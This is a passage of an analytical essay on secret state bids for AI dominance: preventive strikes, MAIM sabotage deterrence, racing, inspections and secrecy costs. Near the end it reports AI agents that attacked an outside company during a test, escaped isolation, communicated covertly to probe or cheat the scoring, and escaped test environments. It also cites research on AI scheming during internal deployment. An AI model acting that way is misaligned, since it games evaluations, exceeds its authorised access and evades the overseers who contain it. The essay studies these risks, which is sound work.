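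Satellites provide only part of the missing information. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more activity at Pickaxe Mountain in 2026 than in any earlier year. The site could be for assembling centrifuges, enriching uranium or working on weapons. *"Surge In Construction" Seen At Iran's Suspected Nuke Site At Pickaxe Mountain* (NDTV, 2026) reports that the analysts could neither confirm nor refute an Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges there. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) describes another buried complex, near Behjatabad, where work began in December 2025. One analyst thinks it may be a missile base, but says it is too early to be sure.

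This fits the warning in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that attacks can drive a program underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, thinks the fighting may have convinced some people in Iran's government that they need a bomb. As of March 2026, his agency had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program.

### War by mistake

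*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) uses game theory to explain why a state might attack another that is not arming. In the model, one state can invest in weapons that would shift the balance of power, and its adversary can attack before it has them. If the adversary is certain to detect the investment, there is peace, because the threat of attack deters any investment large enough to be worth attacking. If the investment may go undetected, the first state is tempted to finish the weapons before its adversary finds out. The adversary knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence.

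A simplified version with illustrative numbers shows how this works. Suppose a successful secret build-up would gain the target 100 units and lose its adversary 100. Arming costs the target 30 and an attack costs it 100. Attacking costs the adversary 20 and always works. If the target arms with probability q, and the adversary would find proof with probability d, then an adversary that has found nothing should put the chance of a secret build-up at

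q(1 − d) ÷ (1 − qd)

It gains on average by attacking if this is above 20%, the cost of an attack divided by the feared loss. If the target never armed, the adversary would never attack on suspicion, and arming would then be tempting. If the target always armed, the adversary would always attack. The only stable outcome is for each to choose with probabilities that leave the other with nothing to gain by changing course. When the chance of proof is low, this gives:

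| Chance of finding proof if the target arms | Chance that the target arms | Chance of attack when there is no proof |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 63% |
| 20% | 24% | 50% |
| 30% | 26% | 25% |
| 35% or more | 0% | 0% |

In the first three rows, four out of five attacks without proof hit a target that was not arming. As detection improves, the target arms slightly more often because the adversary is less willing to attack on suspicion alone. Once the chance of proof reaches 35%, arming is no longer worth the risk, so detection can keep the peace even when it is far from perfect.

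Mistaken attacks become more common when attackers expect smaller losses. If a state expected to lose 10 units by attacking instead of 20, a 10% suspicion would be enough to justify it, and nine out of ten attacks without proof would be mistaken. Debs and Monteiro reach the same general conclusion and apply their theory to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when many American officials expected a quick and easy victory. Iran's present situation looks similarly dangerous because the loss of inspectors has made proof harder to find.

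*Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that models of this kind predict too much war. Governments don't know how power will shift and have to estimate it from past and present capabilities. The paper's own model includes this uncertainty, which makes war less likely. A government unsure whether AI will ever give a decisive advantage might likewise wait. But a government that was convinced AI would give one, and couldn't see what its rival was doing, would be in the situation that Debs and Monteiro describe.

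### Whether AI helps hiders or finders

Allison and Herzog simulate a race between technologies that help states hide nuclear weapons programs and technologies that help others find them. Each side has a score, and the difference between the scores determines the chance of detection:

advantage of hiders = hiders' score − finders' score

In 2025 the hiders' score starts at 20 and the finders' at 50. The hiders' score then grows smoothly until it levels off at 120, and it grows faster if AI improves faster. The finders' score rises only in jumps, because governments and inspectorates have usually improved after a crisis such as the discoveries in Iraq. The chance of detection never falls below 10%. States begin secret programs at a rate of one every twenty years, but in some runs they try up to four times as often when hiding looks easy.

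The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years.

| How fast hiders' technology doubles | Ordinary detection upgrades | Early, much larger upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, more attempts when hiding is easy | Larger upgrades, more attempts when hiding is easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Every 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
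| Every 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

A value of 1.44 means a 76% chance of at least one undetected program. Better detection almost removes the risk if AI progress is slow but does little on its own if progress is very fast. In that case Allison and Herzog recommend controlling the hiders' technology or reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. In the basic version, detection falls from 98% when the finders are 10 points ahead to 12% when the hiders are 10 points ahead, so the result depends almost entirely on when the hiders catch up. With the fastest AI progress, they catch up after about a year. The model also assumes that rapid AI progress helps hiders continuously, while finders get occasional upgrades. This may be accurate for the IAEA, but an intelligence service could buy the same commercial AI as the hiders and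 use it immediately.

The rate of attempts is uncertain too. Allison and Herzog partly justify their rate by counting four clear secret nuclear efforts that came to light after 1991, two of which had begun earlier. As with Grimes's leak rates, nobody can count the efforts that stayed hidden. Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to compare policies, not as a forecast.

Even with fast AI progress, a state could not make bomb material without uranium and machines to enrich it. Inspectors concentrate on that material because the final work on a weapon can take place in a small laboratory. Chips limit a leader in AI less than uranium limits a bomb maker, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, while a given bomb design needs a roughly fixed amount of uranium.

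### Stronger targets and less time

Iraq, Syria and Iran were much weaker in the air than their attackers, and none could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Iran has done serious economic damage by keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed and has attacked data centers, but it could not threaten the United States with destruction. China could, and the United States could make the same threat against China if a Chinese project were the target.

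States have held back from attacking even much weaker rivals. American officials considered striking China's nuclear program before its first test in 1964, and they considered striking North Korea's in 1994. In 1994, they feared what a war would do to Seoul, which North Korean artillery could reach. Both countries went on to build the bomb. A rival that discovered a nuclear-armed state's preparations for a decisive act would have more reason to fear retaliation, but it might also have more to lose by waiting, and these cases can't show which concern would be stronger.

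These cases show how slowly governments can respond. Israel took about five months to act on the photographs from al-Kibar, and Natanz was first bombed almost 23 years after it became public knowledge. Centrifuges need months to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, so a government that discovers them usually has time to debate the evidence. If a leader needed only weeks to prepare a decisive AI-enabled act, a rival that wanted the level of proof Bush had asked for might not have time to get it.

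A strike on an AI project might also achieve less than one on a nuclear program. Iran may have saved its uranium by moving it on trucks, but it still has no more than it had before. An AI developer could store copies of a model's weights in several countries before an attack. Destroying the leader's largest data center would then remove computing power that might take years to replace, but the leader could restart the same system on its remaining chips.

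## Deterring a secret AI bid by threatening to sabotage it

An attack on a leader's data centers might come too late or destroy too little, so some strategists would rather deter the leader by threatening one. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, argue that great powers are already moving toward a standoff based on such threats. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

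### Why a rival would not wait

The argument starts from the position of a state that is behind in AI. If another country builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, that country may soon have weapons that no other state can counter, and perhaps a way around nuclear deterrence. If it loses control, the AI threatens everyone. The state that is behind could lose its independence either way, and promises would not reassure it. Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American assurances of peaceful use, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. The state that is behind would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a leading state that expected this would not attempt it.

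The name MAIM is a play on mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, the rival acts before it has been harmed, so most of its attacks would be preventive strikes. It would start with spying, which it does anyway, then move on to covert interference with training runs, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers or their power supply, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the leader a chance to back down before the next. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, adds steps that China might consider against the United States, including assassinating researchers and exploding nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to wreck electronics.

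Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose ways to keep the standoff from turning into a war. Governments would tell one another which AI projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond to them. They would build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals took it as an escalation. Eventually they would accept inspections, which would also help rivals avoid attacking data centers that only served ordinary customers.

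### Catching the bid in time

The threat depends on the rival noticing the project soon enough and being able to stop it. The earlier example of preventive war, in which success was worth 100 units to the state that armed and the program cost it 30, shows how much. Let q be the chance that the rival discovers the project and attacks in time, s the chance that the attack stops it, and P any further damage that the attack does to the leader. On average, the leader gains

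100(1 − qs) − 30 − qP

The threat deters the leader if this is below zero.

| Chance that an attack stops the project | Further damage to the leader | Chance of a timely attack needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 35% |
| 50% | 100 | 47% |
| 100% | 0 | 70% |
| 50% | 0 | Even 100% is not enough |

This is a problem for MAIM, because its supporters want sabotage to be limited. Limited sabotage is less likely to start a war, but the less it hurts the leader, the more reliably the rival has to detect and stop the project for the threat to deter. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND similarly objected in 2025 that a state that gives up its AI program in response to a threat loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it might as well keep going and hope to avoid sabotage.

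Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the leader continues. The leader would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid an attack. If it ignored several warnings, its rivals would also have a much better idea of its intentions.

Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, doubts that rivals would see enough of each other's work to detect a secret bid. They can count chips and data centers but might miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model, which a Chinese company built for much less than American competitors were spending, surprised officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. A rival watching the United States would have to track at least a dozen laboratories working on frontier models, some of them at several sites. Arnold also describes a false alarm, in which the United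 States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence. More intensive spying might reduce both errors, but the spies could also steal the rival's methods, and the rival may not believe that they were only monitoring its progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of this but say that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that visibility would be just as poor if MAIM had never been proposed. But a government that has publicly promised to attack may feel obliged to act on evidence it would otherwise have treated with caution.

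### Where to draw the red line

Hendrycks and his co-authors say that an "intelligence recursion" should trigger sabotage. They use the term for a large number of AI systems doing AI research entirely on their own and designing their successors, as distinct from people doing research with AI as an assistant.

The change from one to the other could be gradual. If AI did 80% of a company's research one month and 83% the next, it might never clearly cross the line in any one month. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare this to slicing a salami, since no single slice seems worth a war. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, speaking only for himself, adds that a model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, whether or not its developers intended that. A foreign government would have to judge all this from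 outside, when even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at a particular task and often improve it considerably after training.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague line can still deter. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is imperfect, because a whole country would notice a cyberattack that cut off its electricity, whereas AI could take over a company's research without anyone outside the building noticing.

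Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with Abecassis about how long a recursion would take. He thinks it might finish before rivals could identify it and respond. They say that most projections give it months to years to produce superintelligence. If a rival took two months to notice a recursion, and then the five months Israel took to act after sharing the photographs from al-Kibar, it would attack in the seventh month. That would be in time to stop a recursion that took a year but too late for one that took six months. A rival could save time by planning the attack in advance, while a leader could gain time by hiding the early stages. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so neither side can settle the question with evidence.

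But recursion can also be too slow for MAIM. Delaney points out that if progress is slow enough, the leader may never get far enough ahead to threaten anyone, so its rivals would have no reason to attack. MAIM is best suited to progress that is fast enough to frighten a rival but slow enough for it to react.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr rejects the idea of a sudden final step. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, sooner in some fields than in others. He thinks even a very capable system would need years to turn discoveries into finished products. A decisive act would then be much harder, and sabotage to prevent it would make little sense. But he is describing progress that everyone can watch. If a leader hid a year of small advances and a rival discovered them all at once, the rival would see a sudden jump.

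Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Outsiders can see both, and governments would have years to respond. But such a line would also block much harmless AI, and far more companies would have reason to oppose it.

### Would sabotage stop the project?

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that the attacks would work. Companies can rebuild a destroyed data center or move the training elsewhere, and future methods may not need one enormous site. Abecassis has similar doubts about cyberattacks. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could restart from an earlier copy. Malware designed to ruin chips would have to work on many kinds of hardware belonging to different companies, and operators could limit the damage by turning off the power. In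 AI war games he has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other. Both sides lost time, but he had not yet seen a game in which sabotage halted AI development.

If an AI project needs twelve more months of work and a rival's attacks destroy two months of progress every six months, the project takes sixteen months instead. If both countries attack each other's projects at this rate, the one that was ahead stays ahead.

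Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Public data partly support him, since the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database hold only part of the world's AI computing power. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI work requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large data centers, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They also say sabotage has to achieve less than some critics assume, because it needs to delay superintelligence only for some years, until governments can set up inspections that both sides trust. A comment defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that even stealing a model's weights is a form of sabotage, because it reduces the leader's advantage.

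The leader could also deter the rival from attacking. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said the United States might use nuclear weapons after a very damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

Delaney estimates the probability of the main steps in the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to be disempowered if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months and, if it does, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%. These estimates are one analyst's guesses, but they show how someone can think each step is more likely than not and still expect MAIM to fail.

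### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

Until 2026 nobody had much evidence of what happens when a military attacks large commercial data centers. On March 1, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of Amazon's size. Kahn (2026) reports that the resulting outages affected banking and payments. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon supports the American military.

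Amazon's data centers had guards, fences and cameras, which can keep out intruders but can't stop drones. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) describes structural damage, power loss, and water damage from putting out fires. Amazon said within days that recovery in the UAE was progressing. But in September it announced that it could not restore its cloud region in Bahrain or one of its three zones (separate groups of data centers) in the UAE. BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE* reports that Amazon was still working on the other two zones and that several sites in Bahrain had been damaged, more than it had acknowledged in March.

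A few drones therefore put expensive data centers out of action for more than six months, long enough to meet Delaney's definition of successful sabotage if an AI project had depended on them alone. But Amazon kept operating elsewhere and told customers to move their work to other regions. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes the company as saying that the data it could not recover was "hosted exclusively" in the affected zone. Copies of an AI model's weights stored in another country would have survived.

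These sites were also close to Iran, in small countries already under attack. Drones would have to fly much farther to reach a data center in Indiana or Inner Mongolia, unless someone smuggled them in, as Ukraine did in Russia. And Iran was already at war with the United States when it attacked, so the attack is weak evidence of whether a country at peace would dare to do the same.

### Racing instead of attacking

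A rival that discovers a leader's project might try to catch up. It could put more chips and people to work, steal the leader's model, or save time by taking fewer safety precautions.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how knowledge of a competitor's progress affects how cautious a team chooses to be. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster that harms everyone.

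Suppose two teams are racing, each with a capability equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each thinks losing to the other would be as bad as a disaster. If both know that one team leads by 0.2, and that team chooses a safety level of 0.5, the other can win by choosing any level below 0.3. The leading team can rule this out only by lowering its safety level to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.8, it could choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance would be 20%. The average lead between two such teams is one third, so the average chance of disaster is about 67%. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance is 50%, so this race is more dangerous on average when both teams know the lead.

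*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, reaches a less pessimistic conclusion by allowing the weaker team some chance of winning. Teams compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut more corners on safety when they learn they are close. When each team already knows its own capability, revealing the other's usually reduces the risk, except in races where a small lead almost guarantees victory. A race for a decisive strategic advantage might well be such a race.

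In both models, the loser cannot attack. A team that learns it is hopelessly behind stops competing, which leaves the winner free to be careful. In the real world, that may be the most dangerous thing for a competitor to learn. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leader or stealing its models. News that the leader was far ahead could therefore provoke some competitors even if it calmed others.

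### Protection that looks like preparation

A leader that feared sabotage could spread its chips over many sites. If an attack has an 80% chance of destroying any one site, a project in a single building has a 20% chance of surviving. If the leader divides the same chips equally among twenty sites and the attacks succeed or fail independently, four sites will survive on average, and the chance that at least one survives is about 99%. A single surviving site, with a twentieth of the chips, would be of little use for training the next system, but it might be enough to run a finished one. However, twenty small data centers far from the company's known campuses could look to a rival like a covert project.

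Putting computers underground raises similar suspicions. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that anyone can easily bury today's largest data centers, which are huge and give off a lot of heat. A leader that tried would seem to expect an attack, and its rivals would wonder which of its plans might provoke one, as other governments wondered about Iran's plant at Fordow.

Better computer security is harder to see but may matter more, since it could shut out the spies a rival relies on. Delaney's list of policies for people who favor MAIM includes not aiming for Level 5, the security standard meant to stop the most capable states. But the leader would then be deliberately leaving its weights within reach of its main competitor, and a government with a large lead seems unlikely to agree to that.

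According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a state that protected its AI project heavily while rejecting inspection and negotiation would confirm its hostile intentions. The attacks on Amazon weaken this inference, because owners of data centers now have an obvious innocent reason to protect them. BolNews cites a Reuters report that the UAE is considering scattering the buildings of Stargate UAE, a planned 5-gigawatt campus, across the country, putting some underground, using blast-resistant concrete, and installing defenses against drones and missiles. A country preparing a decisive act might take the same measures, but the risk of attack is enough to explain them in the UAE's case.

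Some RAND researchers think that protecting AI programs from attack is stabilizing. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's programs, and he also wants the United States to hide, scatter and harden parts of its own. His reasoning comes from the Cold War, when neither superpower could gain by striking first because the other's weapons would survive. He thinks MAIM gets this backwards by keeping both sides permanently ready to attack. Frelinger and Mueller also hope to deter conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient (*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, 2026).

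Which side is right depends on what the rival fears. If it fears losing its own data centers in a surprise attack, protecting them makes it less nervous and gives it more time to think in a crisis. But if it believes the leader is about to disarm it, the leader's bunkers make things worse, because they take years to build and the rival would have a reason to attack before they were ready. Wildeford and Delaney describe an even more hard-line version of this policy, in which the United States also promises massive retaliation and makes its progress difficult to judge. They call it risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. This version would also give excellent cover to a leader that really was planning a decisive act.

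### Inspections that show where to aim

Inspections could in principle replace much of this guesswork, and both MAIM's supporters and several of its critics want them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why states so often refuse. Inspectors have to see enough to verify that a state is keeping an agreement, but what they see may also help an enemy attack it. If any access sufficient for verification would also reveal too much to the enemy, the states will go on arming even though both would be better off with a deal. One of their cases is Iraq after the Gulf War, where inspectors looking for weapons could also learn how the regime protected itself.

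Inspecting an AI data center raises the same problem. To check that its chips are serving customers and not training a secret system, inspectors would need to know which machines do which work. They would probably also learn where the power and cooling come in, which buildings matter most to the company's research, and how well the owner protects them. An attacker would want the same information. MAIM's supporters might welcome this, because they want AI projects to remain vulnerable. But the state being inspected has to agree to the inspections, and it may suspect that the inspectors are choosing targets.

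Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to persuade a state to admit inspectors. Abecassis calls this circular, because the rival would be threatening to enforce a limit that it can't monitor until the inspectors are inside. The rival could instead threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but he expects states to resist that as blackmail. The rival would also learn little from a refusal, since an innocent leader afraid of being bombed would want to keep inspectors out, as would one planning a decisive act.

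## What secrecy costs in safety testing and legitimacy

A leader that keeps foreign inspectors out of its data centers also keeps out people who might notice that its AI is unsafe. Compartmentalizing information can also hide a danger from the people who work beside it, as it did at Oak Ridge during the Second World War and later in the Soviet nuclear power industry.

### What the workers didn't know

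If enough uranium-235 collects in one place, it starts a chain reaction. A bare ball of the metal has to weigh roughly 50 kilograms for this to happen. But less than one kilogram dissolved in water can be enough, because water slows neutrons, which makes them much more likely to split other atoms. The radiation could kill anyone nearby, though there would be no nuclear explosion. Somebody who knew only the first figure would think a few kilograms in a tank were harmless.

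Richard Feynman, a young physicist from Los Alamos, visited Oak Ridge and was shocked at how little the staff knew, according to Going Postal's *Richard Phillips Feynman*. They were wheeling around glass containers of uranium solution, and the Army told him not to explain the danger. On his superiors' advice, he replied that Los Alamos could not be responsible for the plant's safety unless the staff were informed, and the Army gave way. The dialogue probably comes from Feynman's own stories, but the Nuclear Museum confirms that he helped the engineers find a safe way to store the material. The Soviet agent George Koval worked at Oak Ridge from 1944, so Moscow had a source there while the Army was still keeping basic safety facts from its workers.

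Chernobyl's RBMK reactors, a Soviet design, had control rods with a neutron absorber and a section of graphite below it. When operators lowered a fully raised rod, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the power there rose before the absorber arrived. If nearly all the rods were up, an emergency shutdown could cause a power surge. According to *Reasons and scale of the accident*, on the Chernobyl plant's website, tests in December 1983 measured this effect at a plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4, which exploded in April 1986.

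An earlier warning came in 1975, when part of the core melted in an RBMK reactor near Leningrad. Officials then required operators to shut a reactor down if fewer than the equivalent of 15 control rods remained in the core. A Chernobyl operator, writing in Nuclear Engineering International, says staff there and at other plants thought the rule was meant to keep power evenly spread. He had an interest in saying so, but INSAG-7, a 1992 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, also found that Chernobyl's staff did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident. The agency's first report on Chernobyl, in 1986, had largely blamed the operators.

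Secrecy was only one cause of the Chernobyl disaster. The plant's website also cites slow or abandoned plans to improve the reactors, and the operators broke a rule they knew. Still, the Leningrad accident was one of many kept secret. *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record* counts at least thirteen serious accidents at Soviet power reactors before 1986, and says the state hid them even from the industry's own managers and operators. The operators badly needed this information, which foreign governments could have done little with.

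The people testing an AI system for a decisive act would need to know what the system was for. A system that behaves well as a programmer's assistant might not stop when ordered to in the middle of an attack on a thousand data centers. A leader that hid the purpose from its testers would learn only how the system behaves in other uses. If it told them, the number of people who knew the purpose might grow from twenty to a hundred.

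### The case against building AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo makes the fullest argument against secrecy in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guesses that new AI abilities typically exist for three to nine months before the public hears of them, and he expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep the AGI secret for longer while they use it to build more powerful systems. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the AI could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. They could ask outside experts, but each one might leak the secret.

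Kokotajlo thinks these conditions would most likely produce a superhuman AI that has the wrong goals but that the people in charge believe is safe. If the AI did turn out to be safe, those people would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

He expects a company to tell the president early, to guard against whistleblowers rather than to allow oversight. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who was already in on the secret would think the whistleblower was a traitor.

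In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) raise similar concerns about "internal deployment", the use of an AI system only within the organization that developed it. They worry that an AI doing a company's AI research could be scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and could gain access and resources without anyone noticing. They also worry that a company using AI to do its research could accumulate enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before outsiders knew.

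Current rules would reveal little of this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that most legal duties begin when a company releases a product. A leader that kept its best system off the market would therefore avoid many of them. Stix and Pistillo's team reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that most definitions of "deploy" could be read to include internal use. So a regulator might have more authority than companies assume, but it would have to know the system existed before it could use that authority.

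The safety a leader loses by keeping its group of reviewers small depends on how hard the flaws are to find. Suppose each reviewer has a 2% chance of noticing a subtle flaw. If n reviewers work independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.98ⁿ. The table compares this with the chance that at least one reviewer is a spy, at the Los Alamos rate.

| Reviewers | Chance that all of them miss the flaw | Chance of at least one spy in two years |
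|---|---|---|
| 30 | 55% | 6% |
| 100 | 13% | 18% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 45% |

The 2% is invented, and reviewers who share an employer and training tend to miss the same things, so the real benefit of adding more of them is probably smaller. But a newcomer can help more than the arithmetic implies. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman recalls being sent to Chicago early in the bomb project to learn what each group was doing. One group had been working on a problem for three months, and he made a suggestion that solved it in half an hour.

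Andrew Critch objects to the plan itself, arguing that the intention to carry out a pivotal act does harm even if nobody acts on it, because it makes other people trust the developer less and impairs the developer's own judgment. Outsiders who suspect such a plan have reason to treat the developer as a threat. The plan can go ahead only if the AI is safe and nobody else can be trusted to act responsibly, so the planners have a strong motive to believe both. Secrecy also leaves fewer critics to correct them. In *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch recommends seeking the same change through many acts by many people and institutions. He concedes that this takes more coordination, but thinks it may be more practical and carry less extreme risks. Someone who expects a reckless competitor to finish within months will doubt that there is time for it.

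### What openness gives away

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would intensify the race and help whoever cut corners on safety. He changed his mind because he thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening even if the American public doesn't. He points out that Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project while most of Congress did not.

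Leopold Aschenbrenner agrees that China is likely to get hold of the secrets of American AI companies, but concludes in *Situational Awareness* that the companies should guard them far better. He argues that if China stole the weights and the key algorithms, the United States would lose its lead and the time it could have used to make superintelligence safe. But security improves safety in this way only if the United States uses its lead to proceed cautiously, which outsiders cannot check if everything is secret.

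In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom separately considered openness about source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He argued that sharing code and science, and possibly capabilities, could leave the leading developers so close together that none could adopt a safety measure that slowed it down without falling behind. Openness about safety techniques and goals seemed beneficial to him, both for people alive now and for later generations.

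The two sides disagree mainly about how much rivals would learn from published test results. China's intelligence services may well get an American company's results even if the company doesn't publish them. But smaller American competitors and terrorist groups have no intelligence services, so publication could help them even if China learned nothing new.

### Publishing the results but not the weights

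Kokotajlo now favors a compromise in which the public knows what the newest systems can do, scientists can study those systems and criticize the developer's safety case (its written argument that a system is safe), and the weights stay secret. Once a system reached a certain score, the developer would have to publish its internal models' best results. It would also have to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it used internally, and let employees criticize the safety case publicly without asking permission. Stix's team proposes more limited disclosure, in which developers describe a system's capabilities and safeguards to selected employees and government agencies before using it internally.

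A thief would need the weights and methods to run or copy the system, but outsiders can often judge its safety without them. However, the information needed for safety testing can't be completely separated from the information worth stealing. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model that reasoned at length before answering, and kept the method secret. Four months later, DeepSeek published a comparable model and its method. Knowing that something works helps competitors decide what to research, and a high score shows thieves which weights are worth stealing. Some safety tests also depend on details of the training, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives as a reason the company can't publish everything relevant to safety.

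An ordinary AI company could tolerate these drawbacks, but a leader preparing a decisive act could not accept the compromise at all. Accurate test results would reveal the system's capability, and truthfully stated goals would reveal its purpose. If the leader published everything except the military results, the rival and the safety reviewers would lack the results they most need.

### How OpenAI's agents exposed themselves

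OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The incident matters for concealment because the victim knew about the attack before the developer knew its agents were involved. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, three days after it ended. OpenAI realized only on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which it published in August.

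OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scoring worked and were less interested in stealing the answers, whereas press accounts, including Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, describe them as trying to cheat on the test. Hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the motive METR described, which matters to anyone trying to prevent a repetition.

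Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model before release could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. So an unreleased system had revealed some of its abilities to a stranger. Anthropic's models have also escaped from test environments that should have been sealed and entered the systems of real organizations.

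A covert project's agents could also reach outside computers during testing. If each test had a one in a thousand chance of this, a thousand tests would have about a 63% chance of it happening at least once. If the agents reached a computer in the rival's country, the rival could study the attack directly, without needing a spy. The leader could disconnect the test computers from the internet completely, but it would then know less about how the system behaves on real networks, where a decisive act might have to work the first time.

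An accident also brings in people whom the leader can't easily refuse. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on the allegation, but a lawsuit can still force a company to hand over internal records, unless the government persuades the court to protect them as state secrets.

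### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside his company with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The two companies have since acted rather differently.

Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR had started work there. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they have company hardware, office space, and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged matters and details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity group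 SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before they publish. Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, though bank examiners have legal authority.

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. The terms vary, as the table shows for three of the agreements.

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publishing |
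|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access like that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions in narrow categories; METR may say whether they were justified |
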